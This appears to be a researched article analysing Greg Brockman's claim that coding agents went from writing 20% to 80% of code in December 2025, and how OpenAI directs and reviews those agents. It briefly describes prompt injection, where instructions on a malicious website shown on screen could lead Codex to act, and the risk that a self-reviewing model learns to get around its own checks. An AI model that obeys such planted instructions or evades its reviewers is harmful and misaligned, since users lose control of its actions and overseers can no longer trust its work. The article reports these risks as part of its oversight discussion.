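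Some programmers didn't experience a sudden change. Developers told Nolan that the industry had been changing slowly for a year, as models took on more complicated tasks. *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding*, by the engineer Addy Osmani (writing as addyo), quotes a commenter who had moved from pasting code into ChatGPT to using agents so gradually that no single moment stood out. On the podcast he summarised in April, Willison was still predicting that half of engineers would have AI write 95% of their code by the end of 2026. Although 95% is a higher bar than 80%, he evidently expected the share of code written by AI to keep rising for many programmers.

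The kind of project matters too. Osmani had seen agents write more than 80% of the code in his new side projects, but found large existing codebases very different, especially when a team shared them, because an agent can't infer the team's unwritten rules. Most professional programmers work on software that already has users, but many of the most enthusiastic accounts concern new or personal work: Karpathy's dashboard, Ford's old side projects, and Ashworth's application, which had an audience of three.

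Agents can also work well on old codebases. In March Lütke used one to speed up Liquid, Shopify software he had begun in 2005. After about 120 automated experiments, Liquid ran 53% faster on the company's benchmarks. Willison thought its 974 unit tests contributed a lot to this result, because the agent could check after every experiment that it hadn't broken anything. Many old codebases lack comparable tests.

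Much of the code from that winter was also of little use. Over the holidays, Willison had an agent write a version of the programming language JavaScript that runs inside another language, Python. In his May talk, he called it buggy, slow and insecure, and admitted that he had quietly retired quite a few other projects from the same weeks. All of that code would count towards the agents' share of December's code, though no programmer would have spent the time to write it by hand.

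## What Brockman said in April 2026

Brockman gave the figures 20% and 80% to two interviewers in April 2026, but he applied them to code only in the second interview. On the Big Technology Podcast in early April, Kantrowitz brought up December 2025 and asked what had happened then. Kantrowitz described it as the point when people began to trust a machine to code for hours without interruption. Brockman accepted this description and said new models had gone from "being able to do like 20% of your tasks to like 80%".

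Those words describe what the models could do. A programmer can have a tool capable of 80% of her tasks and still give it only 30%, because she doesn't know how good it is or doesn't trust it with customers' money. Later in the interview, Brockman described an "overhang" between what models can do and how people use them, and he thought a massive shift was still to come even if the models never improved again. By that reasoning, models able to do 80% of programmers' tasks in December were probably doing much less than 80%.

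He also stressed the starting point, saying "It didn't go from 0% to 80%". The 20% suggests he had in mind people who already gave agents part of their work, since someone who had never used a coding agent would have started from zero.

### Lin's question and Brockman's answer

At AI Ascent on 20 April, Lin asked whether a startup that built a product now would have to rebuild it in two years, when a new model had changed everything around it. He also asked whether founders needed to keep out of OpenAI's way to avoid being run over. He had raised this with Altman at an earlier event.

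In the transcript, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, Brockman advises founders to "lean in" because the tools have become incredibly useful, but he doesn't address the worry about competing with OpenAI. He points to what happened "over the course of December", saying "I think that we went" from agentic coding tools "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code". He adds that this took the tools from "kind of a sideshow to being the main thing that you're doing".

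This is a stronger claim than the one he made earlier in the month. A programmer might not use a model that can do 80% of her tasks, but if it writes 80% of her code, it has already changed how she works. Brockman didn't mention the change in wording and may not have noticed it. Kantrowitz had asked about coding, so Brockman may have used "tasks" loosely to mean the same thing.

Brockman had used the word "sideshow" before, when he told Kantrowitz that AI as a whole was going from a sideshow to the main driver of economic growth. At AI Ascent he may have been using the percentages in much the same way, to say that agents had gone from doing a small part of the work to doing most of it. If so, the exact percentages are not very informative, and a rise from 35% to 65% would have supported the same advice to founders.

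He then said he thought the same change was coming to "all computer work this year", but gave no figure for how much of that work AI already did. Programming is also an unusually favourable case, because most presentations and sales plans can't be tested automatically the way code can. Brockman had conceded to Kantrowitz that OpenAI had been less able to train models on work that is hard to grade, such as poems. In the same interview, he said he expected AI to manage almost any intellectual task on a computer within a couple of years. This forecast and the one for 2026 could both be right, since agents could do most computer work by volume well before they could do nearly every kind of it.

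### Whose code he meant

In the sentence about December, the natural reading of "we" is people who write software. The code in that sentence is "your code", and "these agentic coding tools" covers Claude Code as well as Codex. A listener who knew that Brockman ran OpenAI's products might take "we" to mean the company, but nothing else in the sentence could connect the figures with OpenAI.

Lin seems to have understood it that way. Lin then asked how OpenAI was using Codex differently from everybody else, which would have been an odd question if Brockman had just been talking about OpenAI.

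It is less clear whose code Brockman meant by "your." The word can mean anybody's, and most listeners probably took the remark to be about programmers in general. But he was answering a question about how startup founders should build, before an audience made up largely of founders, and he may have been thinking mostly of people like them. Many of them had small, new codebases and good reason to try the latest tools, so an estimate of 80% is much easier to believe for their code than for a bank's or an airline's.

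Brockman didn't say whether he meant lines, tasks or merged pull requests, and he cited no survey or usage data. He also didn't say which tools or models had caused the change, although he had told Kantrowitz that new model releases were responsible. He began the sentence with "I think", so it is best read as an informed impression. He had good sources to base it on, including his own engineers and OpenAI's figures on Codex use, but he didn't say that he had used them. Karpathy had given the same two numbers in January, but his claim was clearer because it was only about his own work.

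### The other 80% in the talk

About two and a half minutes before giving the December estimate, Brockman used 80% to describe progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that can do all kinds of intellectual work as well as people. Lin asked whether OpenAI had a formal definition of AGI, and mentioned that his colleagues Pat Grady and Sonya Huang had published a piece arguing that, functionally, it had already arrived. Brockman said OpenAI did, but that everyone had their own intuitions, and that in his view the world was "about 80% of the way there".

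That figure is a guess at how close AI is to AGI, which has no agreed definition, and not a measure of the share of code written by agents. In early April Brockman had put it at 70% to 80%, and in Versolexis's transcript of the podcast he called where to draw the line "more of a vibe and a feeling than it is science". Hassabis was also giving fractions. His AI Ascent talk, listed among the related videos on the YouTube page for *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, has a title that puts the world three quarters of the way to AGI.

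Brockman was evidently comfortable putting a percentage on AGI, which he openly acknowledged he could not measure, so it would be unwise to assume he was more careful with his figures for code. However, the share of code written by agents could in principle be measured, so the December estimate, unlike the one for AGI, could be proved wrong.

### The systems engineer

Brockman gave his most detailed example at AI Ascent just after his answer about AGI. He asked, "does anyone here feel better at writing software than GPT-5.4?" Someone apparently did, at least at writing kernels, the small programs that do the heavy calculations for AI on graphics chips, where speed matters a great deal. Brockman replied that OpenAI was seeing massive gains even there, given "the right setup for your problem". He then told a story about a systems engineer, apparently the same one he had mentioned to Kantrowitz,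 in more detail than before.

The engineer had got no value out of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. He had written a design document for a complicated optimization and planned to have his team work on it for the next week. On a whim, he gave it to the model and went to bed. When he woke up, the model had implemented the design, found that it was slow, and reworked it several times until it ran well.

The successful model was probably GPT-5.3, though the transcript of the talk leaves some doubt. It has a full stop after "as well for 5.3", which puts GPT-5.3 among the models that were no use and would make GPT-5.4 the successful one. The words make better sense with the full stop after "as well", so that the engineer got nothing from GPT-5.2 either and prepared the document for GPT-5.3. That would match what Brockman had said on Kantrowitz's podcast a few weeks earlier. In the Versolexis transcript,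 he mentions improvement "between 5.2 and 5.3" and goes straight on to the engineer. A second transcript has the same wording, although the edited version of the interview leaves out the model numbers.

Both readings put the engineer's change after December. According to Brockman, the engineer got no use out of GPT-5.2, whose launch Fortune (2025) reported on 11 December. GPT-5.3-Codex followed in early February. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March and notes that there was no GPT-5.3 Thinking, so "5.3" almost certainly meant the Codex model. Brockman was already telling the story in early April, so the change came within about two months of the model's release if it was GPT-5.3, and within about one month if it was GPT-5.4.

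Brockman described a jump in December, but his best example was of someone who made it in February or March. His estimate can still be right for programmers in general even if some of them lag behind. But for agents to write 80% of all code, programmers who still write all their own can produce no more than a fifth of the total. If they produce a tenth, agents have to write about 89% of everyone else's. The engineer worked at OpenAI, where the newest models were easy to get and many colleagues already relied on them. Elsewhere, more programmers had probably yet to get useful work from an agent.

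The kind of work probably explains the difference. A new optimization of a large system has few close precedents and requires many steps in a row to go right. A commenter on the YouTube page for *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* had the opposite experience, calling GPT-5.2 "the breaking point" and saying the later GPT-5.5 hardly seemed different. The commenter also recalled giving GPT-5.2 very precise instructions, mostly drafted by other models.

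The engineer's document may have helped in a similar way. He had already worked out what to build and written it down for a team, which may be a large part of why the model could work through the night without asking him anything. Brockman didn't say whether the engineer had given earlier models such a complete description. If he hadn't, some of the improvement came from the instructions rather than the model. Brockman also didn't say how much faster the program became, or whether the team found anything to correct before using it. The share of code a model writes is a poor measure of how much of the work it did, since in this case the model may have written every line by following the engineer's design.

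### GPT-5.4, Codex for everyone and Chronicle

Brockman spent the rest of his answer to Lin on OpenAI's products. He described Codex as changing from a tool for software engineers into one "for anyone who's doing work with a computer". He had changed his mind about this recently. In early April, Kantrowitz reminded him that he used to talk about Codex as a product only for developers. Brockman explained that he had been thinking of the many software engineers around him at OpenAI, but had since come to see the technology as "mostly not about code at all".

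Brockman reasoned that the Codex app combines an agent that can write software with a general harness that can use all sorts of tools, so the same agent can do office work if the harness is connected to spreadsheets, documents or email. He told Kantrowitz that a member of OpenAI's communications team had connected Codex to their email and Slack and used it to summarize a lot of feedback. Brockman himself had Codex change settings on his laptop that he could never remember how to find.

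He was more cautious about it in that interview than on stage. He admitted that the app was still quite hard for people who weren't software engineers to use, because setting it up could produce errors that only developers would recognise. Motivated people could "jump through the hoops". He expected OpenAI to remove these obstacles and thought this would be much easier than building a capable model. Still, ordinary office workers struggled to install the app in April, so it had a long way to go to become the main way of doing all computer work by December.

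OpenAI (2026) announced Chronicle on X on 20 April, saying it would use recent context from the user's screen to improve memories in Codex, which OpenAI had released in preview the week before. Brockman told the founders that Chronicle could see and remember everything they were doing on their computers, so they could ask it what they had been doing five minutes ago. In a post on 20 April, Brockman (2026) called it an experimental feature and "surprisingly magical to use".

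According to OpenAI's documentation, *Chronicle*, the feature takes pictures of the screen while the user works. From time to time it starts a Codex session in the background, which sends selected pictures and the text in them to OpenAI's servers and turns them into notes. The notes go back to the user's machine as ordinary text files, which Codex can consult for later requests. While it is running, Chronicle deletes screen pictures more than six hours old. OpenAI says it doesn't keep the pictures on its servers after processing, unless the law requires it, and doesn't train models on them.

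The feature was available only to ChatGPT Pro subscribers with a Mac, outside the EU, the UK and Switzerland, and they had to switch it on themselves. OpenAI warned that it used up a subscriber's allowance quickly and that other programs on the computer could read its unencrypted notes. There was also a risk of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions for an AI in material it will read. If a user opened a malicious website, Codex might follow instructions on the screen.

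Chronicle fitted Brockman's main advice, which was about context. He thought people spent far too much effort explaining to their computers what was going on, and he recommended a "one-time investment" in giving AI the information it needs. This would help with failures like the one in the online shop, where only the sales department knew that the 50 euros excluded tax, since even a better model can't supply a fact that nobody has written down. Brockman joked that it was "not very nice to the AI" to leave it out of meetings. Chronicle did little to change that, because it had no access to the microphone or the computer's sound, and OpenAI advised users to pause it before meetings.

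### From the stage to YouTube

Brockman said on stage that OpenAI had announced Chronicle that day, which helps confirm the date of 20 April given on Sequoia Capital's event page. The transcript is dated 30 April because Sequoia put the video on YouTube that day. Sequoia released the audio on its podcast, *Training Data*, on 1 May. The episode runs for about 28 minutes, and its title comes from a later part of the conversation, about human attention as the new bottleneck. By then OpenAI had released GPT-5.5, so the model Brockman had presented to the founders was no longer its latest.

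Sequoia Capital changed the claim in the description it published with the recording. According to Sequoia, agents had produced a fifth of people's code in December and had since reached 80%. Brockman had put the whole rise within December, while Sequoia's version has it starting in December and lasting until the spring.

As agents go from writing 20% of code to 80%, the ratio of their lines to people's rises sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1. If the ratio doubled every month, the agents' share would go from 20% in December to 33% in January, 50% in February, 67% in March and 80% in April. That growth would be fast but steady. As Brockman worded it, all four doublings happened within a single month. The slower version is easier to reconcile with OpenAI's statement to Fast Company that Codex token use rose fivefold in the first two months of 2026, though tokens are not lines of code and Codex was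 only one of the tools.

Sequoia's description also put the 80% for AGI and the 80% for code in the same sentence, where a reader could easily confuse them. Few people watched the video at first. According to the page for *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, it had about 6,100 views after seven hours, while Karpathy's talk from the same event had reached 278,000 in about a day. Many people who came across Brockman's estimate in the following days probably read it in a headline.

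## How the remark was reported and what "80% of code" can mean

Press reports of Brockman's estimate differed on whose code he meant and when the rise took place. Benzinga stayed close to his words, reporting that AI tools went from writing 20% to 80% of "developer code" in a single month, in an article that JBizNews republished in part. "Developer code" is a fair paraphrase of "your code", the wording Business Insider kept. However, Benzinga started its quotation just after "I think", so it presented his impression as a fact.

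The Next Web credited Business Insider but changed the meaning, reporting that AI was now writing roughly 80% of "the company's code". It mentioned the December rise only further down, using the version Brockman had given Kantrowitz, which was about tasks. It also said Brockman spoke on "Thursday", apparently 30 April, which was the day the video appeared and ten days after the talk.

The mistake about the company may have come from a different remark. The Next Web quotes Brockman as saying "It's hard to know what percent is not" written by AI, and adds that he had said much the same on a podcast. The podcast was Farnam Street's The Knowledge Project, whose episode *OpenAI Co-Founder* (2026) came out on 22 April, two days after AI Ascent. According to the episode's page, Farnam Street's *Greg Brockman*, he was talking about OpenAI's own code. He may have repeated the line on stage, but it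 isn't in the answer that contains the two percentages. Brockman had therefore described OpenAI's code without giving a number and had given numbers for programmers in general, so combining the two remarks would produce The Next Web's headline.

If it is hard to find code at OpenAI that AI didn't write, AI's share of the company's code is presumably well above 80%. The Next Web instead took "hard to know" as a sign that the 80% might cover any involvement of AI, including autocomplete, and not just lines that AI had written. That could be true of the podcast remark, but it doesn't fit the AI Ascent estimate, in which Brockman specified agentic coding tools.

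Readers could easily confuse the article's figures, because it uses 80% for several things as well as the company's code. These are the share of tasks models can do, the upper end of Brockman's guess about AGI, the share of companies in a survey that saw no productivity gain from AI, and the share of his working time Brockman spends coding.

Telecomlive's *OpenAI president says AI now writes up to 80% of code* changed the timing instead. It put AI's share of "the code base" at roughly 20% around December, with the jump coming afterwards. The description in Sequoia Capital's *Greg Brockman* (2026) can be read the same way, so Telecomlive may not have introduced the change.

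The word "code base" matters because a codebase includes everything people wrote in earlier years. If a codebase has a million hand-written lines and grows by 25,000 lines a month, agents that write 80% of the new lines will have written 240,000 of its 1.3 million lines after a year, or about 18%. Their share rises faster if they also rewrite old code, as Cherny's agents did. But no large, old codebase could plausibly go from 20% to 80% agent-written in a month, so Brockman's estimate only makes sense for new code.

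### Counting the same two weeks in different ways

Even for new code, the share depends heavily on what one counts. Suppose the programmer at the online shop merges ten pull requests in two weeks. An agent wrote eight of them, each a 25-line bug fix. She wrote the other two, each a new 400-line feature, and autocomplete finished some of her lines. The agent made one commit (a saved set of edits in the project's history) per fix, and she made twelve per feature. She spent two hours directing the agent and checking its work, and 18 hours on the features.

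| Measure | Bug fixes by the agent | Features by the programmer | Agent's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 8 | 2 | 80% |
| Commits | 8 | 24 | 25% |
| Lines added | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Programmer's hours | 2 | 18 | 10% |

Both of Brockman's percentages appear in the table, although nothing changed during the two weeks. If she counted any AI involvement, she would get 100%, because autocomplete helped with the features. Tasks are harder to count because they have no fixed size. If she called the eight fixes one clean-up job, the agent would have done one task out of three.

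Hours are the measure that best fits Brockman's remark that agents had become "the main thing that you're doing". Looking at hours also shows why a high share of agent-written code needn't mean that people have stopped programming. The Next Web, citing a TIME profile, reports that Brockman spends about 80% of his working time coding, for 60 to 100 hours a week. He could do that while agents write nearly all the lines, if he counts directing them as coding.

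Companies that publish a share often count lines, which inflates the share of an agent that writes more lines than needed. If an agent and a person each do half the work, but the agent uses four lines for every one the person would use, the agent writes 80% of the lines. If agents always wrote ten times as many lines as needed, as in Karpathy's complaint, they could write 80% of the lines while doing less than 30% of the work.

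### Three routes from 20% to 80%

Suppose everybody agrees to count lines of code. In November, people at a company write 2,000 lines by hand and agents write 500, which is 20% of the total. The company could reach 80% in December in very different ways.

| | Lines by people | Lines by agents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| November, 20% by agents | 2,000 | 500 | 2,500 |
| December, people write as much as before | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
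| December, people write half as much | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| December, the total stays the same | 500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |

All three routes involve the same sixteenfold rise in the ratio of agents' lines to people's, but they leave programmers with different amounts of work. If the total stays the same, programmers type three quarters less code and have 2,000 agent-written lines to check. If they keep typing at the old rate, they have 8,000 lines to check on top of their usual work, up from 500 the month before. Probably few teams reviewed 16 times as much agent-written code in December as in November with the same care. A sudden rise to 80% is more believable if people mostly handed over work they would otherwise have done by hand, or if much of the new code got little review.

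The share also depends on when one counts, and the figures above count lines as they are written. Suppose people at the company with 8,000 agent-written lines reject 2,000 of them and replace them by hand, line for line. The agents then wrote 6,000 of the final 10,000 lines, or 60%, and people wrote 4,000, twice as many as in November. If people instead delete the 2,000 lines without replacing them, the agents' share of the remaining code is 75%. In either case, a log of what the agents wrote would still support the 80% figure.

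Lightly edited lines are harder to assign. If the agent writes the line that checks whether an order qualifies for free delivery, and the programmer then changes the threshold from 50 to 60, a company has to decide who wrote it. Brockman's comment that it is hard to know what AI didn't write may partly reflect this difficulty.

### Google's 75%

Google has reported its share often enough for outsiders to follow the trend. In a blog post on 22 April, two days after Brockman's talk, Pichai wrote that about 75% of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers", up from 50% the previous autumn. Infinity Compliance's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* reproduces the passage. He had used similar wording in October 2024, when he told investors that AI generated more than a quarter of new code, "then reviewed and accepted by engineers", as Futurism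 reported. Kanchwala (2026), in *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, puts the share at around 30% in 2025, before the autumn.

Because engineers approve the code, Google apparently excludes suggestions that they reject. Pichai's phrase doesn't specify how much they may alter the code before approving it, or whether Google counts lines or something else. Particle.news' *Google Says AI Now Generates 75% of Its New Code* also notes that Google has not defined the measure.

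Google's 75% almost certainly includes autocomplete, since the company was already reporting more than 25% in October 2024, four months before Anthropic released Claude Code. Brockman was talking only about agents, so his 80% is less comparable to Google's figure than it looks.

Google's ratio of AI-written to other code rose from about 1:3 in October 2024 to 1:1 in autumn 2025 and 3:1 in April 2026. It tripled in about a year, then tripled again in roughly half that time. That is a ninefold rise over 18 months, while Brockman's figures imply a sixteenfold rise in one month. Google may still have seen a sudden change in December, since there are no figures here between autumn and April. Agents could also have replaced autocomplete without raising the AI-written share, because code from either would count as AI-generated.

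In his prepared remarks to investors in July, Pichai gave no newer figure for the share of code written by AI. He said instead that a team working on the Chrome browser expected to finish reorganising code in three months, work that would have taken two years (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*).

### Anthropic's 80% and 90%

Anthropic has explained its measure more fully than Google. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. A footnote defines this as the share of lines merged to production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company leaders' earlier public estimates of 90% or more included scripts and experimental code, which often never reach a product.

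According to the footnote, the measured figure is probably too low. Anthropic's system for attributing code misses some of Claude's work, and other software generated some of the lines it doesn't attribute to Claude. People therefore typed less than 20% of the merged lines, though nobody outside the company can tell how much less.

Not every retelling kept this careful definition. The Decoder put "over 90" percent in its headline and more than 80% in the article. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* corrected a widely shared post that had changed 80% of the code to 80% of the engineers.

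Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar claim in 2025. He said that AI was writing 90% of the code within Anthropic, then added that this was true "on many teams" and not uniformly. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* concluded from his words and other sources that only a minority of teams had reached about 90%. It estimated that AI wrote roughly 50% of merged lines across the whole company.

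If Redwood Research was right, Claude's share of lines of code at Anthropic rose from about 50% in 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. Anthropic's spokesperson had given Nolan a range of 70% to 90% in January, so much of the rise may well have happened around the turn of the year. That fits Brockman's timing, but the starting point was far above 20%. Anthropic makes Claude Code, so its engineers were probably ahead of most other programmers in using coding agents.

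Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote exactly 80% of that code, the remaining 20% would be 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. If Claude wrote 90%, the rest would still be 0.8 times that output. These figures seem inconsistent with Anthropic's description of its engineers as directing and reviewing more than typing, though gaps in attribution and automatically generated code may account for the difference. Either way, most of Claude's code seems to have added to the old volume rather than replaced it, and Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

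Growth on that scale also means that agents' share of all code can be much higher than their share of the typical programmer's code. Suppose ten programmers each write 1,000 lines a month by hand. Two of them switch entirely to agents and merge eight times as much as before, while the other eight change nothing. Agents now write 16,000 of 24,000 lines, or two thirds, but the typical programmer still doesn't use one. Brockman's "your code" suggests he had the typical programmer in mind.

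OpenAI's own numbers measure other things. *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents* (Constantin, 2026) gives the share of employees who use the agents. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) describes a conference talk by OpenAI's Brian Yang, who said that Codex agents had built the ChatGPT advertising product with no human-written code. That is 100% of the code for one product, which the team built in six weeks. Neither number can be converted into a share of code for OpenAI as a whole.

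### Who gains from high figures, and who can check them

The companies that publish these percentages also sell coding models, and people were suspicious of such figures long before Brockman's talk. McKenna (2024), writing about Google's first figure of 25%, noted that some critics had accused the tech giants of "blowing AI smoke on earnings calls". They thought the companies were advertising the benefits of their huge investments without showing any effect on productivity or savings. Pichai gave the 75% figure in a post for Google's yearly cloud conference, where the company was also presenting an agent platform for businesses.

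OpenAI has at least as much at stake. The Next Web reported that the company had raised $122 billion in 2026 and was aiming to go public at a value of up to $1 trillion, and argued that claims about AI coding helped justify the spending. The publication also pointed to companies that cite AI when they lay off engineers. If AI takes part in most coding but replaces much less of the engineers' effort, those companies may be cutting jobs too early.

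The machine learning engineer Han-Chung Lee argues more specifically, in The Next Web's summary, that companies typically produce rosy internal figures to meet AI adoption targets, and that nobody outside can audit them. Such a target could distort the share even if nobody lies. An engineer who needs to show that she uses AI can ask an agent for a one-line fix she could have typed faster herself, and her manager can choose the measure that gives the highest result. Anthropic says it doesn't reward people for the number of lines they write. This would remove one incentive to inflate the count, but outsiders can't verify it.

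Agent-written code is hard to count from outside. Amplifying's *Claude Code* reports 12.5 million commits and pull requests on public GitHub pages that Claude Code provably produced as of 9 June 2026. This is a minimum, because agents' work often carries no label, and estimates at this scale can vary by 30% to 40% between runs. Anthropic puts the number of commits on GitHub at 275 million a week by mid-2026. Even if Claude Code had produced all 12.5 million in one week, they would have been less than 5% of that week's commits. The true share could be many times higher, and public counts also miss the private codebases where most companies keep their products.

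Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, argues that a model's code can compile and pass its tests without being correct, secure or easy to maintain, according to The Next Web. He is right that a high share of code proves little about its quality, but agents could write 80% of all new code even if much of it were bad.

Sceptics with no coding agent to sell, such as Woolf and Ashworth, reported a change in the same direction, which is the best reply to the suspicion about sellers. Redwood Research's correction also supports this reply, since it cut Amodei's figure almost in half but still left AI writing about half of Anthropic's merged code in 2025.

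This reply supports the particular numbers much less well. The sceptics' experience makes it likely that agents' share rose over the winter, but it would fit a rise from 10% to 40% across the profession about as well as one from 20% to 80%. OpenAI could answer part of the objection by publishing the share of its own code that agents write each month, using a definition like Anthropic's. That would test the headline about "the company's code", but a figure for programmers in general would need data from thousands of companies that don't share their code.

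## How OpenAI's engineers direct and review coding agents

In his post of early February 2026, Brockman explained how he wanted OpenAI's teams to direct coding agents and decide whether to accept their work. By 31 March, he wanted people at OpenAI to turn to an agent first for any technical task, before an editor or a command line. He also wanted the agents to run by default under permissions that OpenAI had judged safe and that were enough for most work.

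The first goal concerns habits, so it doesn't show what share of the code agents wrote. An engineer who asks an agent, dislikes the answer and writes the code by hand has still met it. But the deadline also suggests that the shift to agents was still uneven at OpenAI in February.

### What Brockman asked of each team

Each team was to name an "agents captain" responsible for working out how agents could fit into its work. Good practices can still be hard to spread within a team. OpenAI's Brian Yang describes this problem in the abstract of *Making AI Adoption Work Across an Engineering Team* (2026), a QCon AI talk planned for 16 December 2026, ten months after Brockman's post. One person finds a good way of working, but teammates can't reproduce it, have no time to experiment, or find that it doesn't suit their tasks.

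Brockman also wanted every project to have an AGENTS.md file that people update whenever an agent makes a mistake or struggles. A correction made in one session may not carry over to the next. If the online shop's agent overlooks the confirmation e-mail's separate copy of the delivery rule, a line in AGENTS.md can prevent the same mistake in the next session.

If engineers add to an instruction file after every mistake, it eventually becomes too long to work well. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that abandoned a single large AGENTS.md. The file took up space in the context window that was needed for the task and the code. With so many rules marked as important, the agent couldn't tell which ones mattered, and nobody could easily check which were out of date. The team cut the file to about 100 lines that point to longer documents, and had an agent look for documents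 that no longer matched the code.

Skills are also meant to prevent wasted work. An engineer may spend an afternoon working out the instructions Codex needs to produce a good performance report, and a colleague may spend the next afternoon doing the same. Brockman asked people to save such instructions as skills in a shared place. He also asked teams to list the internal tools they relied on and open them to agents, since an agent that can't read the error logs has to guess why a program crashed. Lopopolo similarly says that information an agent can't reach while it is running, including agreements in chat threads and facts in people's heads, effectively doesn't exist for it.

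The request for fast tests makes sense because an agent may run them 20 times during one task. It would wait ten minutes in total if each run took 30 seconds, but five hours if each took 15 minutes. Clear interfaces, the agreed ways in which one part of a program uses another, limit how much an agent has to understand before it can change something safely. If the online shop calculated the delivery charge in one place and both the bill and the e-mail used the result, an agent changing the calculation wouldn't have to remember to update a second copy.

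OpenAI later added another agent to address the goal about permissions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a Codex mode, released in April, in which a separate agent approves or denies actions that would take the first agent outside its permitted area. The stated aim, quoted in Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*, is to let developers move quickly on low-risk actions and to make higher-risk ones explicit.

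### From a written request to a merged change

Suppose the online shop adopts OpenAI's rules and the complaint about the 50-euro order comes in again. A programmer writes the request and decides what the right answer is, including whether the 50 euros exclude tax. This is the most important decision in the process. After the agent opens a pull request and Codex reviews it, she reads the change and the review, and asks for corrections if she needs them. A colleague then decides whether to approve the change. After the merge, someone decides when to release the new version to customers.

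Brockman's rules for the last part of this process were about refusing "slop", or careless AI output. A human has to be accountable for any code that OpenAI merges. Reviewers should hold it to at least the standard they use for code written by people, and should make sure that the author understands the code being submitted. *How OpenAI Engineers use Codex to Tackle Big Projects with Rigor* (Nicholson, 2025) had already described OpenAI's aim in December as moving faster with agents while people stayed fully accountable for every line that shipped.

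Making engineers accountable for code gives them a reason to look for bugs, though it doesn't guarantee that they will find them. Requiring them to understand the code before review helps the reviewer, who would otherwise be the first person to work out what it does. It also helps anyone who has to repair the code in the middle of the night and may need a colleague to explain it.

That rule has become harder to follow as more people submit code. According to Every, product managers, data scientists and sales and marketing staff at OpenAI now use Codex to write and submit code that runs on the company's internal systems. Someone who has never programmed can explain what a change is for, but probably not why it might fail when two customers order at once, so that understanding has to come from the reviewer.

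According to SonarQube TV's account of a talk by the head of developer experience for Codex, OpenAI distinguishes less critical code from code shipped to devices or the web, which Codex and a person each review.

### Codex as a reviewer

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues wrote in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (1 December 2025) that Codex automatically reviewed every pull request within OpenAI. Sherwin Wu, who leads engineering for OpenAI's developer platform, also put the figure at 100% in *OpenAI’s head of platform engineering on the next 12-24 months of AI* (2026).

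Earlier review tools mostly showed a model the changed lines and perhaps a little surrounding code. Trębacz and colleagues gave their reviewer the whole codebase and let it run code. It caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms, and special training improved it further. Wider access should help in cases like the online shop, where a reviewer that sees only the corrected comparison can't know that the e-mail code contains the old one.

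The team chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers stop reading a tool that keeps being wrong. They wrote down the value of a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

Suppose a comment about a possible crash has an 80% chance of being right and would save an hour's work if it is. Checking it takes five minutes, and a false alarm wastes another ten. On average, the comment saves 0.8 × 60 − 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 41 minutes. A comment about a spelling mistake might have a 90% chance of being right but save only one minute. If checking and false alarms take the same time as before, the average is 0.9 × 1 − 5 − 0.1 × 10, a loss of about five minutes, so the reviewer should leave the comment out even though it is very likely right.

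The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written entirely by itself in the cloud, and 46% of those comments led the author to change the code. If each pull request that drew comments had only one, about one in six of all the Codex-written pull requests was changed as a result. On pull requests written by people, 53% of comments led to a change. The lower rate for Codex's code could mean that the reviewer was wrong more often there, or that authors cared less about code they hadn't typed. Trębacz and colleagues considered the two rates similar and concluded that oversight was not getting meaningfully weaker.

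They got a less reassuring result when they gave the reviewer less and less computing power for reasoning and counted how many known bugs it still found. It consistently found more of them in code written by people, and its performance on agent-written code fell faster as computing power shrank. An earlier reviewing model had flagged all the known bugs and people had confirmed them, so the test couldn't measure how many bugs both had missed.

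Codex uses the same underlying model to write and review code, so a misunderstanding that led to a bug may also lead the reviewer to approve it. Trębacz and colleagues watch for signs that the model has learned to get around its own checks, but they admit that they can't measure this directly. They also call over-reliance a serious risk, since a team may treat a review without comments as a guarantee. That would be especially mistaken here because OpenAI built the reviewer to stay silent when in doubt.

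The company has since given the reviewer more authority. Tibo Sottiaux, the head of Codex, said on a podcast that every pull request at OpenAI has to pass an automatic security check before it can be merged, as reported by 龙 in *Codex主管Tibo：“清晰的意图表达、架构品味与系统把控力”是AI时代最不可替代的*. He called the models superhuman at reviewing code for correctness and security, and gave the example of following a chain of dependencies through many files. They may well be better than most people at that, but he is selling the product, and the report of the interview gives no comparison with human reviewers.

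Teams can also tell the reviewer what to look for by putting rules in AGENTS.md, according to Plushcap's *July 2026 Summaries* (2026), which condenses a post from OpenAI. One such rule warns against changes that would break other programs. For example, the shop's phone app might read the delivery charge from the website under a fixed name. If an agent changed that name to a tidier one, the change would pass every test on the website but break the app. OpenAI recommended keeping the rules short because the number of pull requests was rising and reviewers might otherwise delay the work.

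### A product with no hand-written code

Lopopolo's team went much further than Brockman's rules. From late August 2025 it built an internal product under a rule that people would write none of the code. ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* identifies the product as a desktop agent for data analysis. Three engineers directed Codex at the start, and seven did by February. In five months they merged roughly 1,500 pull requests and ended up with about a million lines, counting tests, documentation and internal tools. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used the product.

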